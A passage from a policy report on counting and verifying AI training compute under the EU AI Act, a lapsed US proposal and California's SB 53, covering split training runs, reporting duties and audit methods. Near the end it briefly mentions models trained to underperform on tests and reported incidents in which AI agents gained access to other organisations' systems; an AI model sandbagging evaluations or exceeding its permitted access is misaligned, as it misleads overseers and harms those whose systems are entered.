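The EU's one-third criterion is also a poor fit for merges with outside models. Suppose a company takes a published model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and merges it with someone else's branch of that model, which took another 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The company's merge used almost no compute, but the branch's training amounts to 37.5% of the original. The Commission's rule on combined weights concerns cumulative totals, so it supports using the 37.5% figure only by analogy. The company should assess how much the merge changed the model before concluding that it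 isn't a provider.

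## Count a run split across sites, companies or periods

Splitting a training run across sites, companies or periods doesn't change which operations belong in the model's total. A developer can train copies of one model in several places and combine them thousands of times during training, unlike merging, which combines models after they have been trained separately. It may also share the work with other companies, or pause for months and finish on different chips. These splits do affect who has to report, and they can keep a legal trigger based on the size of a computing cluster from applying.

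### Training one model at several sites

Large training runs already divide their work among groups of chips. In data parallelism, each group holds a copy of the model and calculates how a different share of each batch of data would change the parameters. The groups then exchange these results, average them and all make the same update, so the copies stay identical.

The groups can be in separate buildings or at distant sites. According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Google trained Gemini 2.5 this way across several nearby data-centre buildings, and NVIDIA tested the method on a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart.

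Each token goes to only one site, so the design formula still gives the run's total if the developer adds up the tokens from every site.

Splitting a run across sites is difficult because the sites have to exchange about as much data as the model contains after every batch. Epoch AI modelled a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP at 23 sites, joined by 4,800 km of dedicated fibre. Each batch would take about five seconds to process and a quarter of a second to synchronise. The run would therefore last at most 5% longer than at one site, and the extra time would be spent waiting, which adds no FLOP. The network would add less than 1% to the cost of building the data centres.

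Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this. Low-communication methods get around the problem by synchronising less often. In DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy for many steps, perhaps several hundred, before the sites compare results:

new shared parameters = old shared parameters − step size × average of (old shared parameters − parameters at each site)

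With a step size of 1, this averages the copies. Every site then continues from the new shared parameters. Training at every site shaped those parameters, so all of it counts.

Infrequent synchronisation can make training less efficient, because the copies of the model drift apart. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that going from one participating site to eight reduces performance as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. Extrapolating the trend to 10,000 sites gives a factor of about six. But in more recent experiments at Google, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 9 billion parameters as eight loosely connected copies and got about the same test scores as with ordinary training.

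If the factor of 1.5 holds, splitting a run can push a model over a threshold. A model that needs 8 × 10^24 FLOP at one site would need 1.2 × 10^25 across eight sites to reach the same quality. Only the split version would exceed the EU threshold, which applies to all the operations the developer performed, even if the training was inefficient.

### The largest runs so far

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, propose separate names for two arrangements that policy discussions often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates work at several distant sites. In decentralised training, a community supplies the chips and no central organisation coordinates the run. Their example of distributed training is OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Their example of decentralised training is INTELLECT-1, from the start-up Prime Intellect, though they note that no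 project was yet fully decentralised.

Companies publish little about their distributed runs, but projects that train over the internet are well documented. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such project at the time of its report and compares it with earlier ones. The compute figures below are calculated with the design formula.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of time spent computing |
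| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 82.1% |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | — |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 94.5% |

Covenant-72B scored about as well overall as Llama 2 70B, an older Meta model trained in ordinary data centres on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant-72B's training compute was about a twentieth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold but almost five times the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models, so the ordinary duties could already apply to a model trained over the internet.

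Using the last column as the utilisation in the hardware formula would greatly overstate a run's compute, because the column gives the share of time spent training, not the share of the chips' peak speed. In Covenant-72B, for example, participants trained for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds communicating, which gives 94.5%.

An open project also has to decide whether to count rejected work. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates in each round of Covenant-72B, but the software used only 16.9 of them, partly to exclude poor or dishonest contributions. If all participants did equal work, counting every chip would give a total 44% higher than counting only the accepted updates. A rejected update changes no parameters, so the natural reading of the Commission's guidelines excludes it. However, the Commission counts the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded,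 if the developer generated the data to select the best of it, and selecting among updates is similar. At Covenant-72B's ratio, a project with 8 × 10^24 FLOP of accepted work would have performed nearly 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in total, and it should explain to the Commission which total it chose and why.

### The US cluster threshold

The lapsed US proposal had a separate trigger for hardware. Its text in the Federal Register (2024) covered anyone who acquired, developed or came into possession of a computing cluster that met two conditions:

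- its machines were "transitively connected" by data-centre networking faster than 300 gigabits per second;
- its theoretical peak was above 10^20 operations per second for AI training.

"Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast connection to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s to reach the limit at the chip's BF16 speed, or about 51,000 at its FP8 speed. The proposal didn't specify a number format, but "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster one, FP8.

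At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the limit performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reaches 10^26 in

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds, or about 29 days.

Ten sites, each a tenth the size of a single large site, can do the same total computation in the same time if they lose no time to synchronisation. Without fast connections between them, none of the ten is a reportable cluster.

| Hardware | Peak of each connected group | Days to 10^26 | Cluster report? | Report of the training run? |
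| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One site | Just over 10^20 | 29 | Yes | Yes |
| Ten sites on ordinary internet connections | Just over 10^19 | 29 | No | Yes |
| Ten sites on fast dedicated fibre | Just over 10^20 | 29 | Probably | Yes |

The answer in the last row depends on whether long-distance fibre counts as "data center networking". If it does, most large companies would gain nothing by dividing a cluster. The links in Epoch AI's 23-site design carry 6 million gigabits per second, 20,000 times the limit. The connections assumed for Covenant-72B carried at most half a gigabit per second. The trigger would therefore cover companies that synchronise at every step, but not projects that use low-communication methods.

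Dividing the hardware didn't remove the duty to report the run, because that duty depended on the number of operations, not where they took place. The cluster trigger gave the government a second source of information, which would have helped if a developer failed to report its run. It also covered owners that trained nothing, such as a cloud company with a large enough cluster whose customers used it only to answer questions with existing models.

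### Who reports when several organisations take part

Under the AI Act, a company that hires contractors to train its model remains the provider and has to count the compute they use. If one contractor pretrains the model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and another continues the training with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, neither reaches the EU threshold alone, but the model's total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds it. The company can notify on time only if it knows both figures, so its contracts should require each contractor to report planned compute before starting and actual compute during training.

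When different people or organisations develop a model for a consortium that places it on the market, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. However, it decides case by case and may treat the consortium itself as the provider. The members should therefore agree in writing who will collect the compute figures and notify the Commission, and whose name the model will carry, since the Act's definition of a provider depends on that name. The guidelines don't discuss what happens if two members each release the model under their own names, but under the definition's wording, both could be providers.

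The start-up Covenant AI led the Covenant-72B project and published the model, so it looks like the coordinator, although at least 70 participants supplied chips. Treating each participant as a provider would be impractical, because participants joined and left freely and none could know the final total from its own work.

Supplying chips does not make a company a provider either. The Commission gives no example about renting computing power, but it says that a developer remains the provider when it uploads its model to someone else's repository, and a cloud company has even less to do with releasing the model than the repository's host does. Suppose a developer rents chips from three cloud companies and uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP at each. The developer has to notify because its total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, but the cloud companies do not. Each cloud company can see only its own part of the run, so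 it is of limited use as a check on the developer's figure.

The same reasoning applies to donated and public computing power. A donor or a public computing centre doesn't develop a model merely by supplying the chips, so the duty should stay with whoever runs the project and releases the result. For example, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announces an open research model trained on computing power donated by the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation. The model has 23 billion active parameters, and the plan was to train it on 18 trillion tokens, or about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes training a model of about a trillion parameters on shared public infrastructure in the EU.

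A university consortium that publishes a model purely for research could also argue that it has not made the model available on the market. The Act defines that as supplying the model "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. The argument is weaker if a member sells services based on the model.

The US proposal required any "covered U.S. person" that conducted a training run above 10^26 operations to report it. The term included universities, research centres and other organised groups as well as companies. If two US companies jointly conducted one run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the natural reading is that both had to report, because the threshold applied to the run and not to each company's share. But the Federal Register text had no rule for when separate work by two companies became one run, or for adding affiliates together. The proposal covered the foreign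 branches of US companies but apparently not their foreign subsidiaries, which are separate legal entities. A US company could therefore have argued that a run conducted by a foreign subsidiary was not its own.

### Adding up different periods and chips

A provider may change hardware during a long run. It can then calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results, as with the run that grew from 8,000 to 20,000 chips. If the provider uses several types of chip at once, the European Commission lets it use their average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

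The weighted average works only if the provider is equally careful with utilisation. Suppose a company trains for 35 days on 6,000 H100 chips at 45% utilisation and 10,000 older A100 chips at 30%.

| Method | Calculation, in FLOP per second | Total after 35 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each type separately | 6,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.45 + 10,000 × 3.12 × 10^14 × 0.30 | 1.09 × 10^25 |
| Averages over all chips | 16,000 × 5.66 × 10^14 × 0.356 | 9.8 × 10^24 |

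The averages give a total that is about 10% too low because the faster chips are also the busier ones, and this wrongly puts the model below the EU threshold. Calculating each chip type separately avoids the error and requires no more data.

Some newer methods make this bookkeeping harder. Douillard and colleagues combined chips of different generations in one run, and in other experiments added chips whenever they were free. In one test, they trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens, using up to four times the usual number of chips for part of the run. The extra chips cut training time by 38%, while total compute stayed the same by design. A company that trains this way might have to divide the hardware calculation into hundreds of periods. The design formula is easier to use because it requires only how many tokens all the copies processed in total.

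Pauses cause a similar error. If a job runs for 40 days, stops for 20 and runs for another 40, the chips were in use for 80 of the 100 days. A company that multiplies all 100 days by the utilisation it measured while the job was running overstates its compute by a quarter.

A pause of any length doesn't change an EU total, because the compute behind a reused checkpoint still counts. Under a per-run rule, the company could argue that a long pause ended the first run and that resuming started a second. The US proposal set no maximum gap. A drafter who wants a per-run rule could rule out that argument by treating all pretraining that continues from the same checkpoint as one run, whatever the gap.

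The threshold in the US proposal applied to the operations in the whole run, not only those in the six months that each notice covered. A single run that used 4 × 10^25 operations every six months for a year and a half would therefore have reached 1.2 × 10^26, and the company would have had to report it.

### Adding work together by parameters or by owner

A law can combine divided work in two ways. It can add all the compute that contributed to the same parameters, whoever performed it, or it can add all the compute of companies under common control, such as subsidiaries of one parent. These rules give different answers when each of two companies uses 6 × 10^25 operations and the threshold is 10^26:

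| Situation | Each company alone | Added by shared parameters | Added by common control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two subsidiaries of one parent train one model | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| Two unrelated companies train one model | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Two subsidiaries train two unrelated models | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |

For a threshold meant to identify capable models, shared parameters are the better basis, because the two unrelated companies in the table produced one large model and the two subsidiaries produced two smaller ones. The Commission's counting rule already works this way for training done by or for one provider. The one-third criterion makes an exception for outside companies that modify a finished model. A drafter should make clear that the exception doesn't cover partners in a joint run, who could otherwise present a shared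 project as a series of small modifications.

Common control is more useful for assigning duties. California's SB 53 includes affiliates in its revenue test, but its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention their compute. Two subsidiaries that train one model together could each claim to have used only half the compute. An explicit rule that treats affiliates as one developer would remove that argument.

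An aggregation rule could also fix the cluster trigger. If the US proposal had added together all clusters under common control, the ten small sites would have been reportable as a group. But the largest cloud companies would then always have exceeded the limit, and the government would have learned little about any one model from a notice that a company owned many chips. The rule would also need a definition of control that covers joint ventures, because a majority-ownership test misses a venture that two companies own equally. It still would not cover projects like Covenant-72B, whose participants are independent.

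### How far decentralised training threatens reporting

The main risk is that a dishonest developer could hide a run by splitting it, since an honest one can calculate its total wherever it trains. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares dividing a run among cloud companies to dividing bank deposits to avoid money-laundering reports, and warns that large runs could become much harder to detect within a decade. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that a determined developer could already exceed the EU and California thresholds without using any single cluster large enough to attract attention, though at a higher cost. Rahman recommends tracking chips and encouraging whistleblowers in response. The calculation extrapolates far beyond the largest real run of this kind, which used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

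Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think fears about split training runs are overstated. In the news site Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they point out that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres for the most advanced models, even if they spread the work over many sites. A government could track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud companies could share information to detect a customer that divides a run among them. Kryś and colleagues agree that low-communication methods don't reduce the number of chips a developer needs, but they consider progress on monitoring too slow.

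Epoch AI also expects internet projects to remain behind the leading companies for the rest of the decade. At the end of 2025, the largest had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest known models. But legal thresholds are fixed while the leading companies keep using more compute, so a project could cross a threshold and still be far behind them. Epoch AI estimates that compute in these projects has grown about twentyfold a year since 2020. If that growth continued from Covenant-72B, which Lidin and colleagues described in March 2026, an internet project would pass 10^25 FLOP in about a year and 10^26 in less than two. Growth could easily slow, because sustaining it would take far more chips each year. Still, Epoch AI calculates that the volunteer network Folding@home, at its peak, had enough raw speed to perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

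Reinforcement learning could make runs easier to split across sites, because generating attempts at a task requires little communication between machines. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 from an existing 32-billion-parameter model, using more than 800 participating machines. The machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model. Counting only the machines that updated the model would therefore have missed about 80% of this stage's compute. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data would include that compute, but the coordinator would need figures from every participant or a record of all the tokens the participants generated.

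Most internet projects so far have been easy to find because they recruit participants publicly and publish their models. Covenant-72B coordinated its participants through a public blockchain. A project with no coordinator would be harder to regulate. The Commission could treat the group as the provider, but a group with no office, bank account or legal representative may have nobody to receive a request for information or pay a fine.

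## Check a reported total and look for missing compute

Even when a regulator knows who the provider is, it must decide whether to believe the provider's figures. In the EU, a provider should have figures even for a model far below the systemic-risk threshold, because the AI Act requires technical documentation for general-purpose models. Erben and colleagues note that the documentation must cover the computational resources used in training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The AI Office can ask to see it. Many open-source models below the threshold are exempt from this requirement, but anyone can count their published parameters.

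### Four ways a total can be too low

The missing compute may be in the wrong account, split between several accounts, dated outside the counting period or absent from any report.

| Class | What the regulator sees | Possible innocent explanation | Records that help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relabelling | Training compute listed as research or data preparation | The rules on experiments and synthetic data need judgement | Logs showing which jobs fed into the final parameters |
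| Dividing | Several totals below the threshold, from runs, companies or sites that worked on one model | Each partner knows only its own share | Contracts and checkpoint ancestry |
| Timing | Work dated before the count began or after it ended | The law doesn't clearly fix the end of the count | Dated checkpoints and approved training plans |
| Silence | No notification | The model really is below the threshold | Cloud records, cluster registers and test results |

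A provider can relabel, divide or misdate compute without meaning to. If it records how it read the rules and tells the regulator, a dispute over the figure is a legal disagreement, but reporting a figure it knows is wrong is misreporting. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, notes that providers face fines for giving the AI Office incomplete or misleading information.

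No case of deliberate under-reporting has been documented so far. Erben and colleagues discuss both false totals and undeclared runs but give no example of either. They do document that outsiders have little information, because developers seldom publish their training compute and often don't explain the estimates they do publish. Rahman warned that a developer could pass the thresholds by splitting a run, but based this on a calculation of what is possible. A regulator should probably expect most wrong totals to come from mistakes and disputed rules, and start with low-effort checks that catch those.

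### What the 30% margin allows

The European Commission accepts any method of estimation if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An acceptable report therefore implies:

0.7 × reported total ≤ actual total ≤ 1.3 × reported total

If a provider reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total can be anywhere from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25, so a provider can honestly report a figure below the EU threshold for a model that is above it. The model is certain to be below the threshold only if the reported figure is below about 7.7 × 10^24, and certain to be above it only if the figure is above about 1.43 × 10^25.

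The margin applies to the estimate, but the Act's presumption depends on the actual computation. If better records later put the model at 1.1 × 10^25, it was above the threshold all along, even though 9.0 × 10^24 was an acceptable estimate at the time. The provider then has to notify.

The Commission justifies the margin on the grounds that precise estimates are difficult to make, for example before training is complete. An error of 25% is easy to excuse in a forecast but much harder after the run, when the provider has its logs. Providers must also document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The regulator can begin by asking for that document for any figure between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25.

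### Compare two estimates

The easiest way to check a reported total is to compare it with a second estimate. Erben and colleagues would require every provider to report both the hardware estimate (from chips and time) and the design estimate (from parameters and tokens). The Commission lets providers choose one method, so the AI Office would have to request the other estimate.

The gap averaged a factor of 1.4 across the experts' 23 models, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a gap of a factor of two is not unusual. The experts would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. A smaller gap doesn't prove non-compliance, but it could still hide a crossing of the threshold.

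They also propose combining the two estimates into one figure, but their report gives two formulas. The main text uses the geometric mean and the annex uses the harmonic mean. For estimates of a and 1.4a:

geometric mean = √(a × 1.4a) ≈ 1.18a

harmonic mean = 2 ÷ (1/a + 1/(1.4a)) ≈ 1.17a

The difference is small, but it can decide whether a model is above the threshold. With estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, the geometric mean is 1.01 × 10^25, which is above the threshold, and the harmonic mean is 9.9 × 10^24, which is below it. The geometric mean seems the better choice because it gives equal weight to an overestimate and an underestimate by the same factor. It also keeps both estimates within the Commission's 30% margin if they differ by a factor of less than about 1.7.

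Finding out why the two estimates differ is more useful than averaging them. Averaging makes sense only if both measure the same thing with random errors, and they often cover different work. If one figure is too high and the other too low, their average is right only by luck.

### An agreement that proves nothing

Suppose a provider reports 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with 10^11 active parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. The provider used 10,000 chips for 50 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. At peak speed throughout, the chips would have performed 4.32 × 10^25 FLOP.

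The provider divides 9.0 × 10^24 by 4.32 × 10^25, gets a utilisation of 21% and puts this into the hardware formula. The hardware estimate is then also 9.0 × 10^24, because the provider calculated the utilisation from that figure.

This needn't be dishonest, because engineers normally calculate utilisation from the number of tokens the chips process, using the same approximation as the design formula. But the regulator needs a figure from a period when the chips were certainly training this model, such as a sample of hours in the middle of pretraining. Suppose utilisation in that sample is 40%. Applying that rate to all 50 days gives 1.73 × 10^25 FLOP, almost twice the reported total.

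The regulator can then ask for a reconciliation, as an auditor would when a company's bank balance and its books disagree. The provider starts from the hardware figure and accounts for everything it left out:

| Item | FLOP |
| --- | --- |
| Hardware estimate at 40% utilisation | 1.73 × 10^25 |
| Idle time and repeated steps | −1.5 × 10^24 |
| Evaluations | −0.8 × 10^24 |
| Exploratory experiments | −2.2 × 10^24 |
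| Discarded branches | −2.5 × 10^24 |
| Remainder | 1.03 × 10^25 |
| Reported training | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Unexplained | 1.3 × 10^24 |

The unexplained amount is 13% of the remainder, well within ordinary error. But if the job logs show that the chips spent this time generating private training data, the unexplained amount belongs in the total. The total is then 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold.

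Relabelling would show up in the deductions, so each deduction needs evidence. For a discarded branch, the regulator can check that the finished model does not descend from any of the branch's checkpoints. For an experiment, it can ask whether the provider reused the parameters or the data. Erben and colleagues suggest accepting cluster-wide averages for very large clusters, where frequent hardware failures make logs for every chip unmanageable. Averages are enough for the first line of the table, but the deductions need records of individual jobs.

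When a chip trains one model while generating text with another, the usual utilisation measure can't separate the two workloads. The experts recommend basing the estimate on the peak speed of the shortest number format in use. On an H100 this can double the estimate, so the result is a cautious upper limit and not grounds for an accusation.

### Use electricity as a third estimate

The regulator can also estimate chip-hours from energy use. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the 10,000 chips would use about 17 gigawatt-hours in 50 days. At 40% utilisation, 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP would need only about 9 gigawatt-hours. A provider that reported both 17 gigawatt-hours and 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP for its model would have to explain the other 8 gigawatt-hours.

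This works only if the energy figure comes from a meter. If the provider doesn't know the energy consumption, the AI Act allows it to base the figure on the computational resources it used. The regulator would then learn nothing by converting the figure back into compute.

Erben and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent set of false figures would pass all these comparisons, because the provider supplies the inputs. To detect such figures, a regulator needs evidence from someone other than the provider.

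### Ask the cloud company

Cloud companies already record what each customer uses, for billing and performance monitoring. Erben and colleagues describe how a regulator could use these records to tell what kind of work a customer did and how much. Renting tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast shared network for weeks is good evidence of a large training run. Technical measurements, such as traffic between the chips, can distinguish training from serving users more reliably.

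The size of the run is harder to establish. In the example, the cloud company can confirm 10,000 chips for 50 days. At 20% to 60% utilisation, that is 8.6 × 10^24 to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the record is consistent with the reported 9.0 × 10^24 but cannot confirm it. The record would cast serious doubt on a report of 3 × 10^24, which implies a utilisation of 7%. Even then, the low figure might be explained if the project was mostly reinforcement learning, for which Epoch AI assumes 5–20%.

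Article 91, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, lets the Commission request documents and "any additional information that is necessary" from the provider of the model. It doesn't mention cloud companies, so the Commission's legal route to these records is indirect. The Commission could ask the provider for its cloud invoices, which are harder to get wrong than an internal estimate because another company wrote them. Erben and colleagues suggest that a provider could voluntarily ask its cloud company for a record to prove the provider's compliance.

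They also list reasons why cloud records will not be enough. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would need to get other governments to cooperate or enforce its law abroad. Cloud companies may object to revealing their customers' business. And if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google, the record is not independent.

Customer checks can help a regulator find companies that haven't reported a training run. Cloud companies would have to identify anyone who rents more than a set amount of computing power, including the customer's owners and purpose, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Executive Order 14110, since revoked, called for a version of this in the US, limited to foreign customers training highly capable models. The checks would give the regulator a list of companies to ask about but no FLOP totals, so they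 couldn't show whether a reported total is wrong. They would also miss companies that own their chips.

### Keep a register of large clusters

A register of computing clusters and their owners would cover those companies. Erben and colleagues say it could draw on public announcements, mandatory reports from owners, sales records from chip makers and, as a last resort, satellite images and electricity data. Few organisations own clusters large enough to train the most advanced models, which makes the register easier to compile.

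A register for the EU threshold would have to include clusters of about 3,250 H100s, which can reach the threshold in 90 days at 40% utilisation. Each H100 performs about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP in that period. The reporting limit in the lapsed US proposal was roughly 30 times higher, at about 101,000 H100s at BF16 speed. The EU register would therefore need far more entries than one using the US limit, and many of the clusters in it would be used for scientific computing or answering users.

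Inspectors can learn almost nothing about the largest companies' individual models from a register. Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which would reach the 10^25 FLOP threshold in about 20 hours if it used all of them at 40% utilisation. Inspectors therefore already know that Meta can exceed the threshold. The register is more useful for noticing a company that owns several thousand chips, offers a model in the EU and has never notified the Commission.

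### Look for models that are too capable

A regulator can test a published model without the provider's records. Language models trained with more compute generally predict text better, and models that predict text better generally score higher on benchmarks. Erben and colleagues therefore propose using a model's benchmark scores to make a rough estimate of its training compute, and investigating models that score unusually well for their reported totals.

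The method is imprecise because large increases in compute produce small improvements in prediction. Suppose the prediction error falls in proportion to compute^0.05, about the rate in early research on language models. Inverting this relationship gives

compute ∝ (1 ÷ error)^20.

If the regulator measures the error 1% too low, its compute estimate is 22% too high. If the measurement is off by 5%, the estimate is off by a factor of 2.7. Benchmark scores add more uncertainty, because compute predicts average performance over many tests much better than performance on any one of them.

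Training methods also improve. If the compute needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, a regulator using a two-year-old curve will overestimate a new model's compute ninefold. The regulator should compare a model only with others of about the same age. Even then, a high score may come from better data or from distillation, which the EU count largely leaves out. A developer can also train a model to do badly on tests, which would lead the regulator to underestimate its compute.

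The results can still justify further questions. If a developer reports 5 × 10^24 FLOP for a model that matches competitors trained with 5 × 10^25, the Commission has good reason to request the training records. If the records show that the reported total is correct, the Commission has found a capable model below the threshold, which it can designate on other grounds.

### Hear from people who know

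An employee may know that the reported total leaves out a stage of training even when no outside measurement could show it. The EU's whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for people who work with providers, and another for companies that build products on general-purpose models.

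Whistleblowers are most useful when a company reports nothing or gives false figures, because someone inside has to know. They are less likely to report relabelling, because an engineer who sees a job listed as data preparation may not know that the Commission would count it, and few people see the whole total. EU protection may also do little for employees in the US, where most of the largest developers are. California's SB 53 protects some of them, mainly staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a breach of that law or a catastrophic danger.

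### Check runs from saved weights

In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system that would give inspectors direct evidence of what chips had done. It has three parts:

- Software built into each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can later retrieve.
- The developer keeps a record of each training run, with enough detail to show how the run produced those weights.
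- Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a large stock outside the system.

An inspector picks snapshots at random and asks the developer to match each one to a declared run. To test the answer, the inspector repeats a short part of the training from a nearby checkpoint and checks whether it leads to the snapshot. A snapshot that fits no record points to an undeclared run.

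Sampling keeps the work manageable. If an undeclared run used a fraction f of the chips' time and the inspector checks n random snapshots, the chance of finding at least one from that run is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

For a run that used 1% of the time, 300 snapshots give a 95% chance, however many millions the chips saved.

Shavit, Dami Choi and David Duvenaud developed the second part later that year in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. Their methods check whether the training data and record that a developer presents produced its model. One method uses the slight, temporary improvement a model shows on text it has just been trained on. If a checkpoint shows no such improvement on the text that supposedly came just before it, the record is suspect. In experiments, the methods caught a wide range of false records, including every attack known from earlier research. But the methods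 start from a model the developer has presented, so they can't reveal an undisclosed run.

Erben and colleagues think a complete system could be very effective against both false totals and undeclared runs, but say the technology isn't available yet. The system would also need agreement among governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers. AI chips don't always give the same result when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors would have to decide how close a match must be. Snapshots would show what the chips computed, but a regulator would still have to decide whether the compute used for an abandoned branch or a batch of synthetic data counts toward the legal total.

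### Enforcement so far

The Commission usually begins by requesting information under the powers it gained on 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, a request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline. If the answers are insufficient, according to Christoph, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself, using an API or the source code, and can then require changes or have the model withdrawn.

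Documents are more useful than an evaluation in a dispute about compute. Access to the model may reveal its number of parameters, but the design formula also requires the number of training tokens, which the weights don't contain. The AI Office would still depend on logs, invoices or witnesses.

The AI Office also has few people to read them. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that the unit using these powers had 36 staff. Christoph cites a study by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, but the office still couldn't do a full reconciliation for every provider. It will have to choose which providers to check closely, and those that haven't signed the code of practice can expect more requests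 and more detailed ones.

The first requests went out on 24 August. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, counted more than 30 recipients in the US, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, also mentioned external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, says those with systemic-risk models received extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler thinks the requests show that the AI Office expects providers to have already checked whether their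 models meet the systemic-risk criteria.

None of these accounts mentions training compute, although the requests may have covered it. Much of the public discussion has been about recent safety incidents, including some in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to other organisations' systems. The Commission has since sent both companies further questions. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

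*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter from November that asks EU leaders to build the capacity to verify what providers declare about themselves, such as their compute use. The signatories, including three policy organisations and two members of the European Parliament, point out that the strictest duties depend on these declarations.

US states have less to verify. California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to report a compute total, so a dispute there would probably begin with a company that published no transparency report and claimed to be below 10^26 operations. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from large developers. New York's amended law is not yet in force.

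## Choose an accounting rule

A regulator can check a reported compute total only after the law specifies which operations count. The EU and California have chosen broadly cumulative counts, but both can revise them, and many other legislatures have not chosen yet. Some proposals count a single run, some count all the compute used to develop a model, and others use spending or test results instead of compute.

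### One project, six totals

Suppose a company pretrains a model, generates private synthetic data, continues pretraining on that data and then applies reinforcement learning. It releases the model and later trains it further for an update. It also uses 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP on a branch that it discards. The figures below are in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU threshold is 10.0.

| Stage | Compute | Running total, parameter updates only | Running total with synthetic data |
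| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pretraining | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Generating synthetic data | 1.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Continued pretraining | 2.5 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 11.0 | 12.0 |
| Update after release | 1.0 | 12.0 | 13.0 |

If only parameter updates count, the model passes the threshold a third of the way through reinforcement learning. If the synthetic data counts too, the model passes it earlier, four-fifths of the way through continued pretraining. A company that planned every stage in advance would have to notify before pretraining in either case. But if it approves one stage at a time, its two weeks start under the narrower count when it approves reinforcement learning, and under the wider count when it approves continued pretraining, which could be months earlier.

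| What the rule counts | Total | Above the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest single run | 7.0 | No |
| Parameter updates up to release, leaving out reinforcement learning as a minor item | 9.5 | No |
| Parameter updates up to release | 11.0 | Yes |
| Parameter updates and synthetic data up to release | 12.0 | Yes |
| Parameter updates and synthetic data, including the later update | 13.0 | Yes |
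| Everything, including the discarded branch | 15.0 | Yes |

### The largest run or the whole ancestry

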